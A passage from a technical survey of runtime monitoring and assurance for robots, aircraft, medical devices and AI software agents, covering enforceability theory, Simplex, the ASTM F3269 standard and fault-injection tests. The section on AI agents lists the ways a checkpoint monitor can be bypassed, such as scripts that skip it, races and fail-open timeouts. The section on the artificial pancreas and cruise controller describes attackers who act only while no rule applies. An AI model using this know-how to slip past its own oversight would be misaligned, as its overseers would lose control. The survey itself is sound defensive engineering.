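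One of their formulas is that an orange or red radiation reading always leads eventually to an aborted mission. This has the same form as the docking rule, so without a model no monitor could confirm it, even after the abort. In a run with a red reading, the monitor with the model confirmed it one event before the abort. In a normal mission, the monitor confirmed eight events before the end that the rover would cover all five waypoints, because the rover had already set off for the last one.

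These verdicts depend on the model as much as on the rover's behaviour. When the rover ignored a red reading and carried on, the first component rejected the trace at the illegal event, and prediction did not help. It would be worse if the wheels jammed on the way back to the entrance, because the rover would send no illegal event for the monitor to reject. The monitor may already have reported that the mission will abort, although it never does.

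The other drawback is computation time. On the rover, both components together took 1.84 milliseconds per event. On artificial, densely connected models, the time rose from about 0.3 milliseconds per event with 10 states to more than 700 with 200 states, and preparation took over six minutes for the largest. Two hundred states is not many, since adding three two-state regions to the warehouse robot's model would raise its configurations from 24 to 192, although that model would probably have fewer connections than the artificial ones. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the slowness to their current implementation and expect a faster automaton library to help.

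### What a monitor can enforce

Preventing violations is harder than detecting them. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studies monitors that see each step of a program just before it happens and have a single remedy, which is to halt the program. He shows that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The monitor sees one run, so it has to judge each run by itself.
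- It can't let a bad trace continue in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the run might end there.
- It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Halting a system cannot enforce every safety property. The ten-minute docking rule is a safety property, but halting the robot after nine minutes guarantees a violation. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing. If the rule counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting could enforce it.

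*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into an exact criterion. The paper divides actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. Roughly, a halting monitor can enforce a policy if every violation occurs at a controllable action. It can enforce "No login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login. It cannot enforce "Every request gets a delivery within three time units", because the violation occurs at a clock tick.

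A monitor that can only observe tool changes can't enforce condition C as worded. It can refuse the command to power the arm, but a technician might change the tool while the arm has power, and that change is itself the violation. A mechanical interlock that holds the tool in place while the arm has power would remove the problem by making such changes impossible. Basin and colleagues note that most subsystems can likewise observe changes to permissions but not stop them. A program can decide whether a policy is enforceable if a finite automaton can describe the policy, though the problem is PSPACE-complete. No program can decide this in general for the richer class of context-free languages.

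*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others as well as halt it. The monitor must be sound, meaning that its output obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy. Under these requirements, edit automata can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. These properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither.

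An online shop may require that no delivery remains unpaid. A delivery without a payment breaks this rule, but a later payment repairs it, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can still enforce it by holding back the delivery until the payment arrives and then releasing both. There are fewer options like this with a robot, because software can hold back a message but not half of a braking manoeuvre, and inserting a "dock" command achieves nothing if a pallet blocks the way.

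Ligatti and colleagues also prove that program monitors can enforce every computable safety property except the one that counts everything as a violation. This only appears to conflict with the limits above, because their monitors intercept every action, and no monitor can intercept the passage of time. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, by Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, characterises both the monitorable and the enforceable properties within the Safety-Progress classification, a finer hierarchy than the division into safety and liveness.

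### Conditions that compare several runs

Some conditions concern sets of runs rather than individual runs. Suppose the warehouse handles medicines as well as ordinary goods, and the contents of each box are confidential. Anyone in the building can see how fast the robot moves. The robot leaks nothing through its speed if, other things being equal, the speed does not depend on what is in the box.

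Observing a single run is not enough to determine whether a robot's speed reveals what it is carrying. If the robot carries a box of medicine at 1.2 m/s, the answer depends on how fast it would have carried a different box in the same circumstances, and that run did not take place. Schneider makes the same point about information flow between two variables in a program. A condition that depends on more than one run in this way is called a hyperproperty. Comparing logs can reveal a leak if two runs differ only in the box and the speed. Confirming that there is no leak requires reasoning about all possible runs, by analysing the program or a model.

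Halting some runs can even create an information leak. A monitor that rules out runs can never break a safety property, because the remaining runs were already acceptable, but it can change what those runs reveal. If the robot chooses between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s at random, whatever it carries, its speed reveals nothing about its cargo. If a monitor then forbids 1.2 m/s with glass vials on board, everyone who sees the robot at 1.2 m/s knows that it has no vials.

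The practical alternative is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check on a single run. Making the robot carry every box at the same speed would prevent the leak. In Schneider's example, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. Such rules also forbid harmless behaviour. The robot has to carry everything as slowly as its most fragile load requires, and the program can't send messages unrelated to the file.

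### Histories that look alike

So far the monitor has seen everything that happened in its one run. In practice the observation function leaves things out, and Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states exactly when this matters. Let H be the set of histories that can occur, obs(τ) what the monitor sees of a history τ, and b(τ) the correct answer for τ. A monitor that always gives the correct answer can exist if and only if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

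obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

In words, any two histories that look alike to the monitor must require the same answer. The proof takes two lines:

1. If the correct answer can be computed from the view, then equal views give equal answers, which is the condition.
2. If the condition holds, answer each view with b(τ) for any history τ that produces it. The condition guarantees that the choice of τ makes no difference.

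Applied to condition C, this shows what happens when a technician changes a tool and nobody logs it.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | inspection | inspection |
| 9:30 | nothing | tool change, not logged |
| 10:00 | command powers the arm | command powers the arm |
| What the monitor sees | inspection, then power | inspection, then power |
| Correct answer | no violation | violated |

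No exact monitor for C exists, because identical views require different answers. A faster computer, a better algorithm or a proof in Isabelle would not change this.

Ferrando observes that refusing every request whose safety the monitor can't determine can keep unsafe requests from getting through, but may also reject safe ones and doesn't recover the lost distinction. For condition C, this policy would make the monitor refuse practically every command to power the arm, because an unlogged tool change could have happened in any gap between inspection and power.

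The alternatives are to let the monitor observe more or to assume more about how the system is used. A sensor in the tool holder would let the monitor distinguish the two histories. Assuming that technicians log every change removes History 2 from H, and the condition then holds. This assumption is easy to write down, but the monitor's verdicts now depend on it, and the monitor cannot detect when a technician breaks it. An interlock that releases the tool only after a log entry is more expensive but gives a reason to believe the assumption.

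Ferrando's own subject is AI agents that use software tools, where a log can lose the crucial distinction in less obvious ways. If the monitor's input does not identify the task, approval for one task looks like approval for another. Filtering can also change what a rule means. Suppose that a rule requires approval within the last six events. If an engineer removes diagnostic messages from the monitor's input to save time, an old approval will look more recent than it is. Not everything has to reach the monitor, though. It can do without the credentials behind an approval if a trusted component checks them and passes on a yes or no. (The same paper has a separate result on when blocking a request prevents its effect.)

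### Lost events and sampling

A lost event is easier to handle if the monitor can detect that something was lost. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that should receive a message from Earth every 30 minutes. If none arrives, the monitor records a gap and identifies the events that could have filled it. When the rover is operating on its own, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a routine ping, 0.05 to an order for maximum speed, 0.03 to an order to stop and 0.02 to an order for low speed. The monitor then keeps all four possible states, weighted by these probabilities.

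The next message can narrow down what the lost message was. A "keep" message, which tells the rover to stay in its present mode, is legal only after one of the three orders, so if the run obeyed the protocol, the lost message was not a ping. The version of the method that assigns probabilities only to gaps leaves the weights of the three orders unchanged, at a total of 0.1. It does not rescale them to 1, because the lost message may have been a ping, in which case "keep" broke the protocol. The 0.1 is not the probability that the run obeyed the protocol, which also depends on how often breaches occur.

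The method has other drawbacks. The number of possible states can grow quickly with each gap, and somebody has to supply the probabilities. Each gap must also stand for exactly one event. This suits messages that arrive on a schedule, but not unlogged tool changes, which leave no gap. Ancona and colleagues built a proof of concept in the programming language Prolog and left experiments in real settings to future work.

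Gaps can also be deliberate, since a monitor that samples the system uses less processor time. Ancona and colleagues trace the probabilistic approach to Stoller and colleagues, who used a statistical model of the program to fill sampling gaps and estimate the probability that a property held. Ancona and colleagues also cite an algorithm by Joshi and colleagues that determines offline whether a temporal formula can tolerate a temporary loss of events.

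For physical quantities, a bound on the rate of change can take the place of probabilities. Suppose the monitor reads the warehouse robot's speed ten times a second and the robot can't accelerate or brake at more than 2 m/s². Two successive readings of 0.25 m/s both satisfy condition A, but the robot could have reached 0.35 m/s between them. To rule out a violation between readings, the average of the two must be no more than 0.2 m/s. With a hundred readings a second, the average can be as high as 0.29 m/s. The operator must therefore either run the robot more slowly or use more computing to take readings more often.

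### Uncertain measurements

Sensor error also makes different histories look alike, since a safe speed and an unsafe one can give the same reading. No monitor can then always be right about condition A, but one can be designed to err in only one direction. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, assume that every measurement error has a known bound and track all the states that the measurements allow. Their monitor reports a violation if any of these states is forbidden. As long as the bounds are right, it never misses a violation, but it raises false alarms.

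The monitor represents the set of possible states as a zonotope, a symmetrical shape defined by a centre and a list of directions in which it extends. Each new measurement adds directions, so the monitor regularly has to replace the shape with a simpler one that contains it. The simpler shape is usually bigger, which causes more false alarms. Earlier monitors used the same simplification method throughout a run. Krsmanović and colleagues choose among four at each step, either by predicting how the choice will affect the shape later or by using a small neural network trained to imitate those predictions. A bad choice can't make the monitor miss a violation, because all four methods produce a shape that contains the original.

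The test used a simulated robot arm with five joints and a region that it must not enter. With the best single method, the monitor raised a false alarm in 29.68% of the checks where there was no violation. Choosing a method at each step reduced this to between 1.76% and 5.08%, depending on how the monitor chose. Most of the gain came from switching between methods, since picking the best one for the current step, with no prediction, already reduced the rate to 1.96%. The monitor missed no violations across roughly 700,000 events.

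Krsmanović and colleagues compare their results with a monitor that never simplifies its shape, rather than with the true position of the arm. Their percentages therefore leave out false alarms caused by sensor error alone, which no method of simplification can remove. Even the remaining rate of 1.8% of checks would mean a false alarm about every six seconds on average, because the monitor checks the arm ten times a second. The alarms probably cluster when the arm is close to the forbidden region, and if each one triggered an emergency stop, the arm would get little work done there.

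## Proofs that a warning comes in time

A monitor for condition B can be correct in every respect covered so far and still report a violation only after the robot has hit somebody. To show that a monitor prevents harm, engineers must also prove that its trigger fires early enough, that a safe response is still possible at that moment, and that the system carries it out.

### Condition B in numbers

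Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s when its sensors detect a person standing 2 m ahead. The brakes take effect after a total delay of δ seconds, which covers computing, communication and mechanics, and then slow the robot at a constant rate a. The time T and distance D that it needs to slow to 0.3 m/s are

T = δ + (1.5 − 0.3)/a

D = 1.5δ + (1.5² − 0.3²)/(2a).

Here are three cases, all with braking at 1.0 m/s².

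| Delay | Person | Time to reach 0.3 m/s | Distance covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | standing | 1.5 s | 1.53 m | deadline met, 0.47 m left |
| 0.6 s | standing | 1.8 s | 1.98 m | deadline missed, 0.02 m left |
| 0.3 s | approaching at 1 m/s | not reached before contact | 1.14 m at contact | collision after 0.86 s at 0.94 m/s |

The first case has no slack, so if the brakes slowed the robot at only 0.9 m/s², it would need 1.63 s and miss the deadline. In the second case, the robot would also touch the person, because stopping from 0.3 m/s takes another 4.5 cm. An operator who can't shorten the 0.6 s delay could lower the top speed to 1.2 m/s, and the robot would again reach 0.3 m/s in exactly 1.5 s.

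In the third case, the collision happens 0.64 s before the deadline, so a monitor for condition B has not yet reached a verdict. The proof that the robot meets its deadline remains correct, but the step from "the robot slows in 1.53 m" to "the robot does not reach the person" fails because it assumed that the person stands still. To stop completely before contact with somebody walking towards it at 1 m/s, the robot would have to detect them almost 3.4 m away or travel at no more than about 0.95 m/s.

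### Allowed states and safe states

A system can satisfy a limit now and be unable to keep satisfying it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it is in the constraint set, the set of states that satisfy all the limits. But it can't stop in time, so it is outside the safe set, which the paper defines as a part of the constraint set that the system, once inside, never leaves under a given controller. A safe set therefore depends on the controller, and weaker brakes make it smaller.

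For a vehicle heading straight for a wall at distance d and speed v, with maximum braking of 1 unit, Hobbs and colleagues derive the condition

v² ≤ 2d.

The warehouse robot brakes at 1.0 m/s², so the formula applies directly in metres and seconds. Ignoring delay, the robot needs 1.125 m to stop from 1.5 m/s.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is the classic design for runtime assurance. Its decision module chooses between the untrusted controller, called the "advanced controller", and the fallback. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998, and describe how Sha later applied the idea to aerospace as "using simplicity to control complexity".

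*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states that satisfy all limits "admissible". The "recoverable" states are a subset from which the fallback controller keeps the system recoverable for ever. In each control cycle, the decision module does the following:

1. It takes the command that the advanced controller proposes.
2. It predicts the state at the end of the cycle if the system carries out that command.
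3. If the predicted state is recoverable, it lets the command through. If not, it gives control to the fallback.

The safety proof is by induction over cycles. If the system starts a cycle in a recoverable state, either the command leads to another recoverable state or the fallback takes over and keeps the system in recoverable states.

At 1.5 m/s and with no delay, the robot needs 1.125 m to stop, and it travels 0.15 m in each 0.1 s cycle. When it is 1.30 m from a wall, one more cycle at that speed would bring it to 1.15 m, which still leaves room to stop, so the decision module accepts the command. At 1.15 m, another cycle would bring it to 1.00 m, which is too close, so the fallback takes over and brakes, stopping the robot 2.5 cm from the wall. If the decision module switched only after the robot had left the recoverable region, braking would begin at 1.00 m and the robot would hit the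 wall at 0.5 m/s. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture*, a common alternative to prediction is to shrink the recoverable region by the most that the state can change in one cycle.

For a robot and a wall, the recoverable region can be calculated with one line of algebra. For a complex machine, it can be too hard to compute, and the part that engineers can certify may be much smaller than the true region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules based on restrictive certificates become conservative. The fallback then takes over when the advanced controller could have continued safely.

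Another way is to simulate the fallback manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as standstill or, for an aeroplane, a circling pattern. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even an unproven fallback can then be acceptable, because if it fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the system follows the last one that passed the check. But predictions become less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts, and the simulation checks only a finite number of points along it.

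Proving that a system stays in a region forever also does not prove that it will slow down by a deadline. Adhikary and Dey (2026) state in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not consider a real-time deadline for correcting the system's course. A Simplex proof that the robot never hits a wall would therefore not establish condition B, which still needs the timing calculation above.

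### When the safe response fails

Two responses that are each safe on their own can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of its permitted area. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may pull up first and cross the boundary while doing so. An integrated design could choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

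The same difficulty affects a recent proof about patrol robots. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) describes a monitor for a robot that must keep revisiting every part of a labyrinth. Each part has an uncertainty value, which rises while the robot is elsewhere and falls while it observes that part. The monitor checks a precomputed region for each part separately and raises an alarm when the robot leaves any of these regions. In three trials with a faulty patrol of ten parts, the alarm came before any uncertainty value reached its limit, and there were no false alarms.

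Nenchev and Sotiriadis prove that the separate checks are equivalent to one check of the whole system. But their definition requires the robot to remain in the region whatever velocity it chooses. The robot could choose to stay away from a part forever, and then any uncertainty above zero would eventually exceed the limit. Taken literally, the definition therefore leaves almost no safe states. It would be more natural to require only that some suitable velocity exists, but then the equivalence fails, because a robot may have time to reach either of two neglected parts but not both.

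The response may also never start. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that Simplex is safe only if the fallback controller and the decision module execute correctly, since the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If a crash stops all three programs, nothing is left to apply the brakes. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel gave the right pump commands but could not send them to the data bus. The backup systems did not take over because the two fuel computers did not indicate that both had failed. A trigger that depends on a component's report of its own health can fail together with that component.

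The response may also be worse than the fault. Rushby recounts that in 1997 the display system of an Airbus A300 rejected a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from it.

Returning control to the advanced controller needs a rule too. If control returns as soon as the system is back in the safe region, it may switch rapidly back and forth, which can wear out brakes and motors. The fallback can instead keep control until a separate release condition holds. For example, Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets out of dives, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

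### Warning states and permissiveness

SMOF, the framework for turning hazards into safety rules, identifies the states that a system must pass through before it breaks an invariant. LAAS calls these alert states, but this report uses the term "warning states". For condition A, assuming that the arm and the speed range never change in the same step, the states are as follows.

| Speed | Arm retracted | Arm extended |
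|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 m/s | no action | no action |
| 0.2 to 0.3 m/s | no action | warning: prevent acceleration |
| above 0.3 m/s | warning: keep the arm retracted | violation |

A timing calculation sets the width of the middle band. If the robot can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and the intervention takes 0.05 s to work, its speed can rise by 0.1 m/s in that time. The warning must therefore begin at 0.2 m/s or lower.

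A robot that never moves satisfies conditions A, B and C, so SMOF also requires permissiveness, meaning that the monitor must leave the robot able to reach the states it needs for its work. A mobile robot, for example, must always be able to reach a non-zero speed again. The monitor therefore cannot permanently cut the power at the first warning, as LAAS says existing safety monitors typically do. SMOF can instead use interventions that end when the danger has passed.

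The engineer lists the possible interventions, along with when each one works and what it does. The tool then searches for an assignment of interventions to warning states that is both safe and permissive. It discards unpromising combinations early and uses a model checker to confirm the result. LAAS also tried treating the search as a game between the monitor and an adversary, but dropped this for performance reasons.

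When the tool finds no solution, it is often because its default permissiveness requirement is very strict. An engineer can replace it with requirements specific to the task, and newer extensions diagnose the problem and suggest additional interventions. However, the resulting rules can be unsafe if the model describes the interventions inaccurately. For example, the lock on the arm may be unable to hold an arm that has already begun to extend. If the model omits this, the rule for speeds above 0.3 m/s is unsafe even though it passed model checking.

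### The ASTM standard for aircraft

Runtime assurance also has an industry standard, designated F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The first edition appeared in 2017. The second is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written with uncrewed aircraft in mind. It lets a manufacturer use a "complex function", such as a machine-learning autopilot, that has not gone through the usual design checks for aviation. Four trusted components surround it:

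- An input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing independently measured quantities.
- A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour.
- One or more recovery functions can keep the aircraft in a safe state.
- A switch passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function.

The standard distinguishes the "predefined bounds", which the system must never cross, from the monitor's trigger threshold, which designers derive from them. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system, even if the monitor reports it perfectly, so the monitor must trigger early enough for the response to keep the system within bounds. The standard includes a section on the order and timing of events and an appendix with an example timing requirement. It is a framework, so designers must still work out the thresholds for each aircraft.

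Nagarajan and colleagues explain the concept of coverage in their account of the reasoning behind the second edition. At every point where the complex function is supposed to operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the larger system safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation there. The same test is useful for the warehouse robot. If the robot can brake at only 0.7 m/s² on a ramp and the delay is 0.3 s, it can meet condition B only at speeds up to 1.14 m/s. Full speed on the ramp is therefore outside the coverage, however good the monitor is.

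The trusted components (the monitor, the switch and the recovery function) must also meet the assurance level that the complex function's job would demand, even if that is the highest level. But they can be much simpler than the autopilot, and engineers can update the autopilot with fewer changes to the certification.

### Monitoring the assumptions

All these proofs have the same form, which Rushby writes as

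A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

One can prove that the system S meets the requirement R under the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. If the proof is sound and the machine matches S, a breach of R means at least one assumption is false. Rushby concludes that writing the argument formally produces a list of things worth monitoring. Checking the detailed requirements of each software unit would be less useful, because certified software usually meets them and the faults tend to lie elsewhere.

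For the warehouse robot, the list would include the following.

| Assumption | Possible check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is at most 1.5 m/s | wheel sensors, continuously | sensor error |
| Total delay is at most 0.3 s | time stamps on each message and command | delay in the brakes, until the robot brakes |
| Braking reaches 1.0 m/s² | a test stop at the start of each shift | a wet patch of floor later on |
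| The person is not approaching | tracking the person | any movement before detection |
| The sensors detect people at 2 m | a second, independent sensor | people whom both sensors miss |

The fourth row shows that an assumption monitor needs its own timing proof. By the time the tracker establishes that the person is approaching, the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the warning would help only if the sensors could track people well beyond 2 m. The last row concerns perception, a problem that tests have to address.

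Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, tried assumption monitoring on a simulated delivery robot with an obstacle coming towards it. The requirement was "passive safety", which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving. (Somebody may still walk into it after it has stopped.) The robot brakes when the distance to the obstacle falls to

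the robot's braking distance + the distance the obstacle can cover in that time + a buffer.

The middle term requires a maximum speed for the obstacle, which was set at 0.2 m/s. A model checker proved the design safe under this assumption. At runtime, a monitor made the robot brake if it observed an obstacle moving faster than this within a certain radius.

The monitor prevented some collisions with obstacles moving faster than the limit assumed in the proof. But with a small radius, the robot collided even with obstacles within the limit. With a large radius, it still collided with obstacles that were fast enough, so a limit on obstacle speed was still necessary.

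Rushby notes that the current situation may not depend on a broken assumption, so the right reaction could be anything from a log entry to immediate recovery. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose working out in advance when each assumption matters. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The assumption that it never misses an obstacle matters only while it reports none, and the assumption that it never reports one that isn't there matters only while it reports one.

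The printed formula has the two assumptions the wrong way round, which is an easy mistake to make. A monitor built from it would stop checking for overlooked obstacles exactly when the vehicle reports a clear path.

Some assumptions can't be checked directly. Ruchkin and colleagues assume that the measured distance to an obstacle is within a fixed error of the true distance. The vehicle has no access to the true distance, so a monitor can only estimate the probability that the assumption holds. Combining such estimates requires care because the assumptions are often related. If two of them each hold with 95% probability, the probability that both hold may be anywhere from 90% to 95%. Their paper proposes this approach, which they were still applying to case studies.

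Rushby uses a 2005 incident on a Boeing 777 near Perth as an example of an assumption that nobody could have monitored. A unit that supplies motion data to the autopilot restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty. The restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty, and the autopilot then responded to essentially random data. Checking the assumption would have required a reliable way to recognise faulty accelerometers, and if the unit had had one, the problem would probably not have arisen. Rushby suggests switching the autopilot to a different data source, which may not have the same faults.

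### From a physical model to a monitor

Engineers can miss an assumption when they list them by hand. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, instead derives the checks from a mathematical model already proved safe. According to Aniculaesei and colleagues, it uses a theorem prover to generate three monitors. The first checks whether the system's behaviour deviates from the model, the second whether the controller's current decision complies with the model, and the third whether that decision could be unsafe in the worst case if the physics deviates from the model by a bounded amount.

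The robot and the wall show the idea. In the model, the controller chooses an acceleration a for a cycle of 0.1 s. It may always choose full braking, a = −1. It may choose another value only if the robot could still stop afterwards. For a robot that keeps moving forward, the proof that it never hits the wall depends on this condition:

(v + 0.1a)² ≤ 2(d − 0.1v − 0.005a).

The left side is the square of the speed after the cycle, and the bracket on the right is the remaining distance. The controller monitor evaluates the formula for each command the real software issues. At 1.5 m/s and 1.2 m from the wall, the command a = 0 gives 2.25 on the left and 2.10 on the right, so the monitor rejects it and the robot must brake.

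The model monitor compares successive measurements. If the speed changes from v to v′ in time t, then under the model the robot must travel t(v + v′)/2, and full braking must reduce its speed by t × 1 m/s². After 0.1 s of full braking from 1.5 m/s, the speed should be 1.40 m/s. If it is 1.45 m/s, perhaps because the floor is wet, the brakes are producing only half the deceleration that the proof assumed.

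That discovery may come too late, because at half the braking rate the robot needs 2.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, and the proof allowed it to get as close as 1.125 m. A deviation from the model also removes the guarantee for the fallback, because the proof that braking is safe relies on the same model. The prediction monitor addresses this by allowing for a range of braking rates. If the range goes down to 0.9 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s must start braking at 1.25 m, and it stays safe as long as the floor allows at least that rate. A wider range covers more floors but makes the robot brake earlier on all of them.

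### Blocking the actions of software agents

Stopping an AI agent from deleting a file requires no braking distance, because a checkpoint can hold the request until the verdict is ready. If the checkpoint refuses the request, the file is still there. Ferrando proves when this is enough to prevent every unsafe effect. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far, x the effect that the agent now requests, and L the set of safe sequences, defined so that every beginning of a safe sequence is also safe. The checkpoint tests whether u followed by x is in L. The result depends on four conditions, which can be illustrated by the rule that at least one of two backup copies must always exist.

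1. **Every effect passes through a checkpoint.** This fails if the agent can run a script that deletes a copy directly.
2. **Checks and effects happen one at a time.** Otherwise two deletion requests may arrive together, each check may find both copies present, and both requests go through. An ordered log does not prevent this. The check and the release have to form a single indivisible step.
3. **The checkpoint rejects every unsafe request.** This fails if its monitor has a faulty rule or lacks the information it needs, such as which copies still exist.
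4. **Rejection, or a failure of the check, really blocks the effect.** This fails if the system lets requests through whenever the monitor is too slow to answer, or if the "block" arrives after the request has gone out.

The proof is again by induction. The sequence is empty and safe before the agent has done anything. A blocked request leaves the sequence unchanged, and a released request must have passed the check, so the longer sequence is safe too.

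Ferrando's controlled tests show how much a monitor's decisions depend on what it observes. In one test, an agent needed approval for an incident before it could send a report about it. With complete observations, the checkpoint blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident's identity from the temporal monitor's input, one unsafe report got through. When the monitor received the reporting requests but not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports. The sequences were scripted, so the results do not measure how often a real agent would attempt something unsafe.

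The proof concerns completed effects, and a monitor that treats attempts as completed effects can leave the agent unable to act. Suppose the monitor's rule is "never request an unapproved action". The first such request violates the rule permanently, even if the checkpoint blocks it. If the policy is to block whenever the rule is violated, all later requests are then blocked, including harmless ones. Resetting the monitor after each rejection is risky because it may also erase approvals or withdrawals of approval. Ferrando instead proposes a checkpoint that checks only whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened, with a separate audit record of failed attempts.

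Doing nothing also counts as safe under the theorem. In Ferrando's main example, an agent responds to incidents in a computer system, and the checkpoint blocks a repair that lacks the required approval. The incident then continues, even though no unsafe effect has occurred as the proof defines it.

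## Simulation and laboratory tests on physical systems

A proof that a warning comes in time depends on assumptions about brakes, delays and sensors. Engineers test monitors by deliberately corrupting a value in the system, which is called fault injection, and checking whether the monitor reports the danger before harm occurs. They do most of this in simulation because many of the runs are designed to end in an accident.

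### An artificial pancreas and a cruise controller

An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose every few minutes and tells a pump how much insulin to deliver. Too much insulin can cause seizures and death, and too little damages tissue. In the early 2020s, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues tested monitors on two simulated artificial pancreases and on the adaptive cruise control of OpenPilot, an open-source driving program (*Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*).

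Each simulation run contained one temporary fault, which set a controller variable to zero, froze it, pushed it to its maximum or minimum, or added an error to it. For the artificial pancreas, there were 8,820 runs of 12.5 hours on each of two patient simulators. For the car, there were 4,800 runs of 30 seconds in four driving scenarios. Between 34% and 40% of the faults led to a hazard, on average about three hours later for one of the pancreas controllers and 6.4 seconds later for the car.

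The monitor is placed between the controller and the pump or pedals, and reads only sensor values and commands. It has twelve rules for the artificial pancreas and six for the car, written in signal temporal logic. One rule classifies leaving the insulin rate unchanged as unsafe when glucose is below target and falling, while the insulin already active in the body is above a threshold and not falling. The form of each rule comes from a hazard analysis. An optimiser then fits the threshold as tightly as it can to data from runs in which an injected fault led to a hazard.

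The comparison monitor for the pancreas is based on guidelines and raises an alarm when glucose leaves the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, changes sharply, or stays unusually high or low for too long. The comparison monitor for the car uses a physical model and raises an alarm when the car would brake at 3 m/s² for at least a second. The percentages below are based on individual control cycles.

| System | Monitor | Hazards missed | False alarms |
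|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas, simulator 1 | fixed guideline | 32% | 2% |
| | rules, thresholds not learned | 30% | 1% |
| | rules, learned thresholds | 2% | 1% |
| Pancreas, simulator 2 | fixed guideline | under 1% | 7% |
| | rules, thresholds not learned | 4% | 2% |
| | rules, learned thresholds | 3% | under 1% |
| Cruise control | physical model | 90% | 1% |
| | rules, thresholds not learned | 12% | 29% |
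| | rules, learned thresholds | 5% | under 1% |

Learning the thresholds made a large difference in the first patient simulator and in the car. In the second patient simulator, the fixed guideline missed the fewest hazards but raised more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues report an increase of up to 4.7 times in the F1 score, which accounts for both missed hazards and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. That figure comes from the comparison with the physical model in the car, which is a weak baseline. A neural network trained on the same driving data did slightly better than the rules and missed under 1% of hazards. However, the rules are easier to inspect and took 2.6 microseconds per check, compared with 18 milliseconds for the network.

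Counting by control cycle also makes false alarms look rarer than they would to a patient. When the researchers instead split each run at the fault and checked each part for an alarm, the learned rules had false-alarm rates of 10% and 6% in the two patient simulators and 4% in the car.

The accuracy of learned thresholds also depends on the training data. In one comparison, thresholds learned from fault-free runs missed 27% of hazards, while those learned from faulty runs missed 2%. Thresholds learned from other patients missed 8% and had a false alarm rate of 8%. Faulty runs provide the best training data, but nobody can inject faults into a real patient's pump to collect it.

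The learned rules gave warnings an average of about 100 minutes before a hazard for the artificial pancreas and two to three seconds before one for the car. Insulin activity peaks after 60 to 90 minutes, so the pancreas warning leaves some time to act. The car's warning is a signal for the driver to take over, and three seconds is short for someone who wasn't watching the road. The physical model's alarm came, on average, after the hazard had begun.

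Zhou and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows every rule and threshold and corrupts the controller only while no rule applies. These attacks caused no hazards with the learned thresholds. In the car, they began to succeed when the researchers set the rules to apply only when the gap to the vehicle ahead was less than about a second. The same attacker could also exploit any hazard that no rule covers.

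The final test ran the monitor on records from a six-month clinical trial of 168 patients. The monitor's F1 score was 0.86, compared with 0.96 and 0.97 in the patient simulators, and it predicted 99.5% of the dangerously high and low glucose episodes in the data. The records contained no injected faults and were processed after they were collected, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor's warnings would have improved treatment.

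### The snowflake problem

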